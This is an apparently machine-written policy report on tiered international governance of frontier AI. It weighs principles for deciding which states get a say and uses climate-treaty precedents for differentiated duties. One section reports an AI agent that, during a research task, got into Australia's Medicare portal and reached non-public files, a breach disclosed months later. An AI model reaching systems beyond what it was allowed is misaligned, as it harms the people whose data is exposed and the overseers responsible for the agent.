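# Tiered governance of frontier AI: a voice for every state, binding duties for a few

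## What is a tiered design, and why has it been suggested for frontier AI?

A tiered design is an international body in which every state has some say but only a few have binding duties. In proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), those few are the states whose companies build the most capable systems. The design has been suggested because these systems can cause harm in any country, yet hardly any country can build them or has legal power over the firms that do. A body open to every state can fairly claim to speak for the people at risk, but it may have no power over the firms. A small group of the states that host the firms does have that power, but its right to decide for everyone else is much less clear.

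AI development is concentrated in two countries and in private firms. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world together 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Private firms made 91% of the notable models. Company managers therefore make many of the decisions that matter most for safety, such as when to release a model and with what safeguards. A government can affect these decisions only if its laws apply to the company.

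The harm could reach many more countries. The panel's experts warned that advanced systems may let novices commit fraud, mount cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and the victims need not live where the developer does. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the problem harder because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor how they use the model or intervene. The experts also judged the Global South (the loose grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) to be disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to absorb the damage. They found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and if a developer lost control of one, there is no obvious reason why the consequences would stay within that developer's country.

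### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few developers can build. A capability holder is a state with frontier AI development on its territory or under its jurisdiction.

The United States and China are capability holders under any definition, but other cases are less clear. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a proposal for reforming the international AI summits, includes a track for states with advanced AI. Its suggested criteria include expert talent and regulation as well as the presence of leading developers. The resulting list comprises the European Union and fifteen states, including Spain, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands. The Netherlands is not a capability holder in the strict sense, but its government has leverage over other countries' AI because a Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market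 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. A treaty that used the strict definition would bind very few states, while one that used the looser criteria would bind many that have never hosted a frontier developer.

Voice is any formal way for a state to take part in a decision, from being consulted to casting a vote. Some forms are weak. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions at the G7 summit in the summer of 2026, but guests like these need the next host to invite them again. Each UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, which does not depend on anyone's goodwill. A review right falls between an invitation and a vote. It lets a state examine how others carry out their duties and demand an account, but not necessarily overrule them.

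A binding duty is an obligation that a state has accepted in law and that others can hold it responsible for breaching. Treaties normally place duties on states, not companies, so a duty concerning frontier AI would apply to companies indirectly. A state might promise, for example, that nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size without a licence. It would then pass a law requiring companies to apply for one. If a company went ahead without a licence and the government did nothing, the other parties to the treaty would have a complaint against the government.

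Many international organisations divide their work between an assembly, where every member state sits, and a smaller executive organ, which takes the operative decisions. This report calls the executive organ the board, whatever name a given body uses. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, the assembly is the General Conference and the board is the Board of Governors.

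### Who has a say and who owes duties

Much confusion about global AI governance comes from treating these two questions as one. Separating them gives four combinations, all of which exist in other fields.

| | Every state owes binding duties | Only a few states owe binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| Every state has a say | Chemical Weapons Convention: every party votes in the conference, and the same ban applies to every party | Tiered design. Kyoto Protocol on climate change: every party sat in the conference, but only industrialised countries had emission targets |
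| Only a few states have a say | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004): the Council's fifteen members adopted rules on weapons of mass destruction that every UN member must follow | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987): the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it, and it bound the two of them |

The bottom-left combination, in which a few states impose duties on the rest, is rare because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The other states must have consented to the arrangement in advance, as UN members did when they agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

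Giving every state both a say and binding duties seems the fairest arrangement, but it makes more sense for chemical weapons than for frontier AI. A great many countries have a chemical industry, whereas most governments would be promising to supervise AI training runs that nobody in their country is conducting. They would still have to pass laws, file reports and find staff, and the UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all.

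An agreement among a few states that binds only those states is probably the easiest to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes such an agreement, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms to conduct frontier training runs. It also includes an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips. But everyone outside the partnership has to accept whatever the partners decide.

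A tiered design is meant to avoid both problems. It places duties on the states where the developers are based and gives other states a voice in how those duties are carried out, or a right to review it. It leaves open who sits on the board, which could have several dozen members or be as small as the two-state council drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It also leaves open how much influence the other states have, which depends partly on whether the right to take part belongs to everyone a decision affects, to those the rules bind, or to those able to create and control the risk.

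The case for giving every state a voice usually starts from equity, and from the fact that the same technology affects different societies differently. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions both but suggests that the strongest argument is practical: a regime has to be global to work, as with pandemics or terrorism, because bad actors can move or hide their location. This is a good argument, but it does not quite support a tiered design. If a developer might move to a country outside the rules, that country needs to be bound by them as well as consulted. A tiered design can achieve this only if its duties apply to any state that comes to host a frontier developer, and not to a fixed list of states. The equity argument does support a voice for every state, but it does not establish how strong that voice should be.

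### The forums that exist in December 2026

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has used its Hiroshima AI Process (described in Global Partners Digital, 2023) to issue guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has its own AI principles and has merged with the Global Partnership on AI. As a result, 44 countries now take part, including six from outside the OECD, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*.

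The main universal forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though China is promoting a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. States created the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, in a UN General Assembly resolution that also set its limits (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States nonetheless came out against it in the Security Council the day before its launch that September.

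The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after eight months of preparation and 1,532 written submissions. By the United Nations' count, it drew delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: the promise of AI for development, persistent divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation because no government or company can govern AI alone. None of these areas covers what the states that host frontier developers should do.

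The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea.

The Dialogue has little power. For up to two days a year, delegations may discuss international cooperation and share what has worked at home, on topics that range from safe and trustworthy systems to open-source software. Military AI is excluded. Delegations do not negotiate a text, and the co-chairs write a summary that commits nobody. The UN presents this as deliberate, arguing that countries can take part on an equal footing when they are not bargaining. The General Assembly gave the Dialogue no authority to make rules, inspect a developer or require a capability holder to answer questions. It will come closest to a decision in 2027, when the co-chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priority areas. Those will feed into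 a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the Dialogue grew. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

The Dialogue does not fit anywhere in the table because every state has a say in it but none takes on binding duties as a result. The G7's code of conduct also creates no binding duties, and fewer states had a say in it.

It is uncertain whether the Dialogue could grow into something stronger. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), thinks that the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes it harder for states to agree on anything of substance. The statements from Geneva support this view. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns reviewed them in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026)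 and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded AI governance in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, never mentioned human rights. They also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a danger to peace or security, the question a tiered design is supposed to answer.

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose figures appear above. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel assesses the evidence each year but does not recommend policy, and the United Nations states that it sets no rules. No country may have more than two members, so the United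 States and China, whose companies develop almost all of the leading models, supply four of the 40. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. It may be the more useful of the two bodies for states that cannot test frontier models themselves, since a right to question a developer's claims is of little use to a delegation that cannot judge them.

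### How many states take part

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The seven members of the G7 were parties to all of them, while 118 countries were parties to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe.

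The advisory body's method raised the figure of 118 states somewhat. It left out purely regional efforts and the UN's own instruments, such as the 2021 UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI. It also gave states no credit for what the European Union or the African Union had done on their behalf. The 118 states were absent from the initiatives it counted, but they may have taken part in other discussions of AI.

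The count is more than two years old, and nobody appears to have replaced it. The scientific panel repeated it in July 2026, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still cited it in November. Participation has clearly widened since the count was made. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 has 91 endorsers, including both countries and international organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations*. Adding it to the original seven initiatives would leave at most a little over a hundred states outside all of them, and possibly far fewer. But the guidelines and principles that the declaration promotes are voluntary, according to the text released by India's Ministry of External Affairs, so endorsing it commits a government to very little.

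Not everyone found the original figure troubling. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* argues that it made sense for the G7 countries to lead because AI had advanced furthest there. This argument gives some support to small clubs in general, but less to the G7, because China is not a member. In 2025, Chinese institutions produced more than twice as many notable models as all other countries except the United States combined. A club that chose its members by capability would start with the United States and China, and the other six G7 countries would need to justify their membership.

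## Which principles decide who should have a say, and what does each demand?

Choosing members by capability needs a defence, as does any other way of settling who gets to decide. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a group cannot settle its own membership by voting, because it would need an earlier vote to decide who the voters are. Membership must therefore be settled some other way, and for frontier AI there are three candidate principles. Under the all-affected principle, those whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, those whom a rule binds or coerces should have a say in it. Under the capability-holder principle, those able to create and control the risk should make the rules that govern it.

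### The all-affected principle

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he argued that people should have a right to take part in any government whose decisions affect them. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and he saw that it could extend to people outside a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be able to take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

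Dahl was writing about governments, whereas companies make many of the important decisions about frontier AI. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, extends the principle to organisations of every kind and also sets a threshold. People should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs:

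1. If people have no influence over a decision, those who make it may disregard their interests.
2. People should therefore have influence over any organisation whose decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests.
3. The decisions of frontier developers, and of the governments that regulate them, regularly or deeply affect important interests in every country.
4. People in every country should therefore have influence over those developers and governments.

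Premise 3 is partly a forecast. It rests on warnings like those the UN's scientific panel gave about cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology and loss of control, so someone who thinks those dangers are remote could reject it. The conclusion is also about people rather than states.

### The all-subjected principle

Dahl supplied the rival principle too. In 1989 he wrote that the demos, the body of people entitled to decide, should include all adults who are subject to an association's binding collective decisions. The best-known argument for extending this beyond a state's own citizens is about immigration. It comes from Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, and has two premises:

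1. Those who exercise political power coercively owe a democratic justification to everyone over whom they exercise it.
2. A state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
3. The state therefore owes foreigners, as well as citizens, a democratic justification for its border controls.

Abizadeh relies on coercion, without rejecting the all-affected principle, because coercion is the narrower ground and his conclusion is stronger if it follows even from that. Coercion matters to him because it takes away a person's independence. Someone who lives under a threat of force is subject to another's will, even if they still have plenty of good options. For a justification to be democratic, he requires that people have the opportunity to take part in making the rules, on terms that respect them as free and equal. Laws that an enlightened autocrat wrote with everybody's interests in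 mind would not meet this standard.

David Miller, an Oxford political theorist, replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that Abizadeh had confused coercion with prevention. In his view, a closed border stops people from doing one thing but leaves them free to do others, so it may restrict their freedom without undermining their autonomy, and it gives them no right to help make the policy. Abizadeh answered in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) that a law against murder also merely prevents something, yet it is coercive because it threatens people with prison, and democrats think that those who live under it are entitled to a say in it. He added that if a woman threatens to kill or lock up a man for eating at a particular Thai restaurant, she coerces him even though he can eat elsewhere.

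Abizadeh has the stronger argument where force is involved. But the two agree that preventing people from doing something invades their autonomy if it leaves them without an adequate range of worthwhile options, which matters for computer chips.

### The capability-holder principle

This principle appears to have no classic statement. It turns up in policy arguments, such as the suggestion that the G7 countries were right to lead on AI because the technology had advanced furthest there. Spelled out, the reasoning is something like this:

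1. A safety rule for frontier AI protects people only if those able to create and control the risk carry it out.
2. Only capability holders are able to do so.
3. Capability holders will reliably carry out only the rules that they have made themselves.
4. Capability holders should therefore make the rules.

The closest argument to this in democratic theory comes from Melissa Williams, whose work Fung and Gray summarise. Democracy requires both limits on power and the capacity to make binding decisions, and the all-affected principle gives no guidance on how to build that capacity. *Can There Be a Global Demos?* (2010), by Christian List and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, makes the related argument that a collection of people counts as a demos only if it could function as an organised, democratic agent. A right to participate in a body that can't decide anything is not worth much. But Williams wants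 people to associate across borders and create an institution with the necessary capacity, rather than leave decisions to whoever already has it.

Premise 3 is the weak one, since states often carry out rules they would not have written alone, because other states have agreed to do the same. Even if the premise were true, it would not justify denying everyone else a say, because it would show only that capability holders must consent to their own duties, which treaty law already requires.

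If control means technical control, the principle gives the say to the companies, and developers would write their own rules. The principle supports rule-making by states only if control means legal power over developers. A government that has this power on paper but cannot tell what its companies are doing would then have a weaker claim than it appears to.

### Objections to a right based on being affected

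In his 2007 article "Enfranchising All Affected Interests", the political philosopher Robert Goodin found that the all-affected principle is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides, so nobody could list the participants until the decision had been made. His solution, which Goodin (2011) restates in *Democratically Binding*, is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

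Fung thinks the problem is less serious than that. He imagines two neighbouring towns that can each decide alone as long as neither harms the other. If one starts building power plants whose toxins drift into the other, the other's residents gain a claim to be included. He treats the principle as a standing reason to adjust who takes part, so the list never has to be final. This works well for pollution, which people can measure and then act on. Goodin's version fits the risk from frontier AI better, because the first serious accident could also be the worst, and a state that gained its claim afterwards would have gained it too late.

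The drawback of Goodin's version is that it includes nearly everyone. He accepts this, and writes of "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere." He also argues that including too many people does no harm, since those with no stake in a question would vote at random and not affect the result. This seems wrong for international bodies, where delegations vote in blocs and trade support on one issue for help on another. Fung avoids this drawback with his threshold and by limiting the principle to organisations. That limit also rules out an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to one woman and all five vote on whom she will marry.

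The objection that the principle includes everyone has less force than usual for frontier AI, because a tiered design is supposed to give every state a voice, and only on one subject. How much say each state should have is still unsettled. Fung and Gray suggest that influence in proportion to a person's stake is the more natural reading of the principle, although it is harder to put into practice than equal votes. An assembly with one vote per state would therefore need further justification. It is also unclear whom weighted votes would favour. A poor country with weak cyber defences may have more to lose from an accident, but the United States and China have more to lose from a rule that halts training.

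Miller objects more fundamentally that having an interest in a decision does not normally give anyone a right to take part in it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Nor should employees of rival firms help decide which firm wins a government contract. Such people can demand due consideration of their interests. In some cases they should also be able to put their views directly to the decision-makers through a consultation, and in fewer cases they should join the deciding body. Miller cites Ben Saunders, among others, for the point that political participation is only one of several ways to make sure decision-makers consider people's interests properly.

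This is hard to apply to frontier AI because a selection committee is supposed to be impartial, while a capability holder has commercial and strategic reasons to let its own developers move quickly. Other states cannot count on it to weigh their interests fairly, so on Miller's view it should at least consult them.

Anna Stilz, in the volume that Fung and Gray edited, makes a different criticism that is harder to answer. A minority can have votes and lose every time, so affectedness may be a poor way to protect the interests that matter most, and guaranteed rights might protect them better. A small state might well prefer a firm right to be warned promptly of accidents over one vote among 193.

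Then there is the vagueness of "a say". Fung defines influence as some causal effect of people's avowed interests or preferences on an organisation's decision, and he distinguishes four ways of having it, using a worker's wages as the example:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The worker bargains with the employer | Generous welfare provision makes the worker less dependent on the job |
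| Indirect | The worker votes for a politician who enacts a minimum wage | The worker lives in a community with strong pro-labour norms |

States have rough equivalents. A government might bargain with a developer, vote in an assembly, have a market too large for the developer to ignore, or benefit from professional norms among engineers. Counting all of these as influence makes the principle workable, since no one could sit on every committee whose decisions affect them. But it also makes the principle very easy to satisfy. If norms are enough, Tongans have a say in what a Californian company does whenever its engineers would feel bad about harming them. Fung accepts that any institutional version must leave substantial room for active influence, and a test for an international body should require it.

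The last objection is to treating states as stand-ins for their people. An assembly of governments gives India, with over 1.4 billion people, the same vote as Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000. Some of those governments do not answer to their people at all. Fung argues that representation through national governments alone leaves too much out, because people can and do deal directly with foreign governments, firms and international organisations. Terry Macdonald, also in the 2024 volume, goes further and argues that communities affected by multinational supply chains are entitled to bypass their governments and take part directly in regulating the companies, because those governments are often more beholden to the companies than to their own citizens. A government courting investment from an AI developer could easily be in the same position.

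Even so, a seat for a government usually gives its people some influence. Fung cites Stephen Macedo's point that membership of bodies such as the World Trade Organization sometimes gives the people of one country more influence over another's decisions than they would have without it. The objection is a good reason to include others alongside governments, but hardly a reason to exclude governments.

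### Why a voice for every state has to rest on being affected

In an ordinary democracy, the choice between the all-affected and all-subjected principles often makes little practical difference, because the people who feel a law's effects most are usually those who have to obey it. A tiered design separates the two groups on purpose. Applied to such a design, the all-subjected argument becomes:

1. Everyone whom a rule binds or coerces should have a say in making it.
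2. The safety rules of a tiered design bind only capability holders and, through them, their developers.
3. Capability holders and the people under their laws should therefore have a say, and no one else has a claim on this ground.

This argument is compatible with a wider voice but gives no reason for one. The case for giving every state a voice has to rest on the fact that frontier AI affects everyone, and how much of a say that justifies depends on which version of the all-affected principle is right. Under Goodin's version, every state's people are owed votes. Miller holds that people whose interests are affected are owed due consideration and perhaps a consultation, so a purely advisory assembly might already give them everything they can claim.

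The gap between the principles may be smaller than this suggests. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the best way to resolve difficulties with the all-subjected principle is to treat it as part of the all-affected principle. Being under a law is one way of being affected by it. If they are right, states inside and outside the rules have the same basic kind of claim, though the claims may differ in strength.

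A designer could also try to bring more states under the rules by applying the duties to any member that came to host a frontier developer, as would be necessary if companies can move. Every member would then have accepted a rule that it might one day have to follow. On Abizadeh's reasoning, that would probably make them all subject to it, since the law against murder coerces even people who have no wish to kill anyone. Miller disagrees. Goodin has pointed out that states now criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever in the world they occur, which formally puts almost everyone under many countries' laws. Miller replies that a merely hypothetical liability is not subjection in the sense that matters, because it does not close off options people might actually choose. By that standard, a country with a serious AI industry and ambitions to expand it would be subject to a conditional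 duty, but Tuvalu would not.

These arguments were made about individuals facing police and prisons, and they apply only roughly to states. A government can usually decline to join a treaty and can often withdraw from one. If *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* is right that coercion needs democratic legitimation only for those subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely, a state that can refuse or leave has a weaker claim to a vote. The claim is much stronger when a state has refused to join and the members enforce the rules against it anyway.

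### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, as Health Tech World reported in *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

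OpenAI notified the Australian government of the breach 84 days after it happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It emailed a public inbox on 10 September. Australia was responsible for some of the later delay, because the agency that received the email first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

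Several decisions lay behind this. OpenAI decided how to run and supervise agents that could reach outside systems, and when to tell the people affected. American lawmakers and regulators decided how far to constrain those choices. On Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, Australians should have had a say in all these decisions from the start, because a breach abroad was always possible. On Fung's version, their claim depends on how serious or frequent such breaches are. Access to statistical files probably did not affect most Australians deeply. Repeated intrusions would strengthen their claim, and OpenAI found this one only when it reviewed past activity after a separate incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Australia has a good claim to be heard on how developers report incidents abroad, and a more debatable one on how they train their models.

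The all-subjected principle gives Australia no say here because, although the agent interfered with a government system, no American rule ordered Australians to do anything or threatened them if they refused. The capability-holder principle would leave the rules to the United States, and Australia would have to hope that they included a duty to warn foreign governments. Stilz's point about rights applies well to this case, since a guaranteed warning within a few days would have helped Australia more than a vote on training standards. But somebody has to propose such a guarantee, which is hard for a state with no place in the discussion.

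### A state that cannot buy chips

Suppose a country's companies and universities cannot buy advanced AI chips because the supplying countries' governments refuse to license the sale. The country had no part in making the licensing rules, which are meant to keep frontier AI under control. It clearly has a claim under the all-affected principle, since the refusal could hold back its research and industry for years.

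It is much less clear whether the country is subject to the rules. They legally bind the exporter, but nobody has ordered the country to do anything, and Miller would presumably call the refusal prevention. The answer changes if the supplier's government also threatens to punish foreign firms that resell the chips, because it is then giving orders to people in other countries. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues that such lawmaking violates a people's right to self-determination when it subjects them to legal norms they have not freely endorsed.

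It may also change if there is no other supplier. Miller accepts that prevention invades autonomy when too few worthwhile options remain. Countries probably still have enough such options today, because they can do a great deal without the best chips, but that could change if whole economies came to depend on those chips.

The hardest case is conditional supply, in which a country gets chips only if it accepts inspections and passes certain laws. The country has no formal duties, but it must follow the rules or go without, and even Miller counts threats as coercive when they aim to make someone perform a particular action. Whether withholding a sale is a threat or just a refusal to do business depends on whether the country was entitled to buy the chips, and states disagree about that. The question matters less under Nancy Fraser's version of the all-subjected principle, in *Scales of Justice*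 (2008). She counts people as subject to any governance structure that sets the ground rules for their interactions, such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, neither of which has a police force. On her reading, a country living under a chip-licensing regime would have a strong claim to a part in making its rules.

Under the capability-holder principle, the refused country has no role. The Netherlands might have one, because its leverage over chip-making machines gives it some control over a risk it doesn't create.

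### A state that hosts a foreign data centre

A country that hosts a data centre where a foreign company trains frontier models is a capability holder, because frontier development is taking place on its territory. A tiered design would bind it, so it should have a say under all three principles. However, its control is uneven. It can inspect the building, cut off the electricity or seize the chips, but it may have no one who can judge whether the model is safe. The staff who could may work in another country and answer to another government.

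If the data centre only runs finished models for customers, the host is no longer a capability holder in the strict sense, although it can still switch the machines off. It has a claim under the all-subjected principle if the treaty places duties on states with large data centres, or if the company's home government regulates what workers in the host country do. The complaint about extraterritorial law is somewhat weaker here than with the chips, because the host let the company in and could have insisted on its own terms.

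People living near a data centre have interests that their government may not share. They share its power grid and would be close to an obvious target in a war, whereas the government may care more about investment and tax revenue. The all-affected principle supports giving those residents a voice, which a seat for their government would not necessarily provide.

### A test for each principle

Under the all-affected principle, every state whose people the decisions regularly or deeply affect must be able to make its case in time, and that case must be able to change the outcome. Consultation without a vote can meet this test, because Fung's definition requires a causal effect, and a board may change its mind even though no assembly can force it to. Outsiders can't see a board's reasoning, so they would have to look for signs such as whether it consults while its proposals are still open and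 whether it has ever altered one after an objection. Voting rules and similar devices might make such changes more likely. Goodin would want a stricter test, with votes for everyone, but a design that fails this milder test would also fail his.

A regime passes the all-subjected test if every state that must obey its rules, or against which others enforce them, has an equal part in making them. Consultation fails this test because a state that is heard and then overruled is still subject to the will of others. The test also covers states that never joined, so if a regime denies them chips until they comply, they are entitled to an equal part in making its rules.

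A design satisfies the capability-holder principle if its rules take effect only when every state able to create and control the risk agrees. A regime that included the United States but not China would fail, and so would one that let an assembly impose duties on either of them against its will. The regime may consult other states or give them a vote, as long as that vote cannot replace a capability holder's consent. A regime that enforced its rules against outsiders would also have to meet the all-subjected test, and it could meet both tests only if each rule needed the approval of both groups, the capability holders and the outsiders.

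## Why should some states carry heavier duties than others?

A tiered design needs a reason to bind the United States and China to safety duties that it does not impose on Kenya or Norway. The nearest precedent is common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle of environmental law under which all states share a duty, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity to address it. The principle has been part of the climate treaties since 1992, and governments still disagree about what it means.

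### What the texts say

The principle first appeared in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Principle 7 is based on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, developed countries acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

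The UN climate convention, negotiated at the same time, has narrower wording. Under Article 3(1), parties should protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. The article does not mention different contributions to the harm. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, attributes the narrower wording to negotiators taking more care over a binding treaty than over a declaration.

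The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the convention's phrase and added "in the light of different national circumstances". The addition was useful because each side could read it differently. China and India could argue that it changed nothing, since capabilities had always varied, while the United States could argue that a country's category now had to change as its economy did.

The International Court of Justice sided with the second reading in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, holding that a country's status as developed or developing is not static. It also found that the principle creates no new obligations and only guides the interpretation of existing ones. The principle therefore gives no one grounds to sue the United States over a training run, and for frontier AI it can at most support an argument about what a new treaty should contain.

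### Contribution and capacity

The principle combines two ideas. Those who did more to cause a problem should do more about it, and those who are more able to act should do more, whoever caused it.

Every government accepts that capacity matters. Contribution is much more controversial, because it suggests that rich countries owe a debt for emissions going back to the nineteenth century. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement mentions historical emissions, but the Court held that they count anyway. Rajamani, who was external counsel for Vanuatu in the case, considers this the opinion's real advance. She also notes that the Court relied mainly on capacity in addressing states' general duty to prevent environmental harm.

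In climate policy, duties based on contribution and duties based on capacity usually fall on the same countries, since those that industrialised early also became rich. Developed countries produced 57% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4%. But Ukraine, which has a long record of emissions from Soviet heavy industry and not much money, would have heavier duties if they were based on contribution. Basing them on capacity would shift more of the burden to Singapore, which is rich but has emitted little in total.

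Frontier AI has similar exceptions:

| | Able to control the risk | Less able to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes a lot to the risk | The United States and China | A state where a foreign company trains frontier models and the government has no one who can assess them |
| Contributes little | The Netherlands, through its control over exports of chip-making machines | Most other states |

The two difficult cases probably call for different kinds of duty. Only a state with a developer under its jurisdiction can license training runs or inspect a laboratory, so those duties should depend on a state's contribution. Duties to control exports, lend experts or pay for testing can depend on its capacity, and the Netherlands could reasonably owe some of them.

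A state that hosts a foreign company is a harder case. The Court said the standard of care depends on a state's capabilities, which would mean that a government with no AI experts owes less care. That would reward a developer for moving to the country least able to supervise it. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland warned that the principle is not a "get-out-of-jail card". A sensible version for AI would let a weak state ask for help with supervision but not let it host an unsupervised training run.

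Some argue for vulnerability as a third ground. The Court did not adopt it, and it does not work well as a basis for safety duties in a tiered design. A country with poor cyber defences has a strong claim to be heard and perhaps helped, but being vulnerable does not equip it to make a foreign model safer.

### Kyoto's list and Montreal's threshold

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied the principle with a fixed list. It gave individual emissions targets for 2008 to 2012 to only 38 countries and the European Community. The targets ranged from an 8% cut for the European Community to a 10% increase for Iceland, mostly measured against 1990. Governments had agreed on this approach in Berlin in 1995, reasoning that developed countries had produced most emissions so far and that developing countries' share would have to grow to meet their needs, as The India Forum's *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated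 Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* explains.

The climate convention set no criteria for its list of developed countries. Countries identified themselves as developed, and Rajamani notes that the result roughly matched the OECD's membership at the time. The list aged badly mainly because, without criteria, there was no test for when a country had outgrown its category. Parties can amend the convention's lists, but only if the country concerned approves. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither was added to the list.

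Meanwhile, the facts behind the list changed. About 42% of human greenhouse gas emissions since industrialisation began came between 1990 and 2019, according to figures that the International Court of Justice cited. Negotiators in 1992 could not have taken these emissions into account. China is still in the same legal category as Burundi and Somalia. A Temple Law School blog post argues that this classification is inadequate but not simply wrong, because China's emissions per person remain well below those of the United States and about 350 million of its people are poor by the World Bank's measure. The convention has no middle category for China. Judge Xue of the International Court counted about 110 developing states between the 40 or so developed ones and the 44 least developed.

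Kyoto's second round of targets ended in 2020 and there has been no third. Rajamani blames this kind of differentiation for the protocol's demise, and the US Senate had opposed it from the start. The Paris Agreement instead requires every country to submit a climate plan and lets each decide what goes in it. Governments must explain why their plans are fair, but they choose their own indicators, and the review every five years assesses only collective progress.

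This would be a poor model for the core duties on frontier AI. A weak climate plan in one country makes warming slightly worse, but weak safeguards at a single AI developer might be enough to cause a disaster. A review that reported only on the world's overall progress would not identify that developer's government.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 5 let developing countries delay compliance by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer countries also covered their agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes. Developed countries had to phase out CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996 and Article 5 countries by 2010, with small exemptions.

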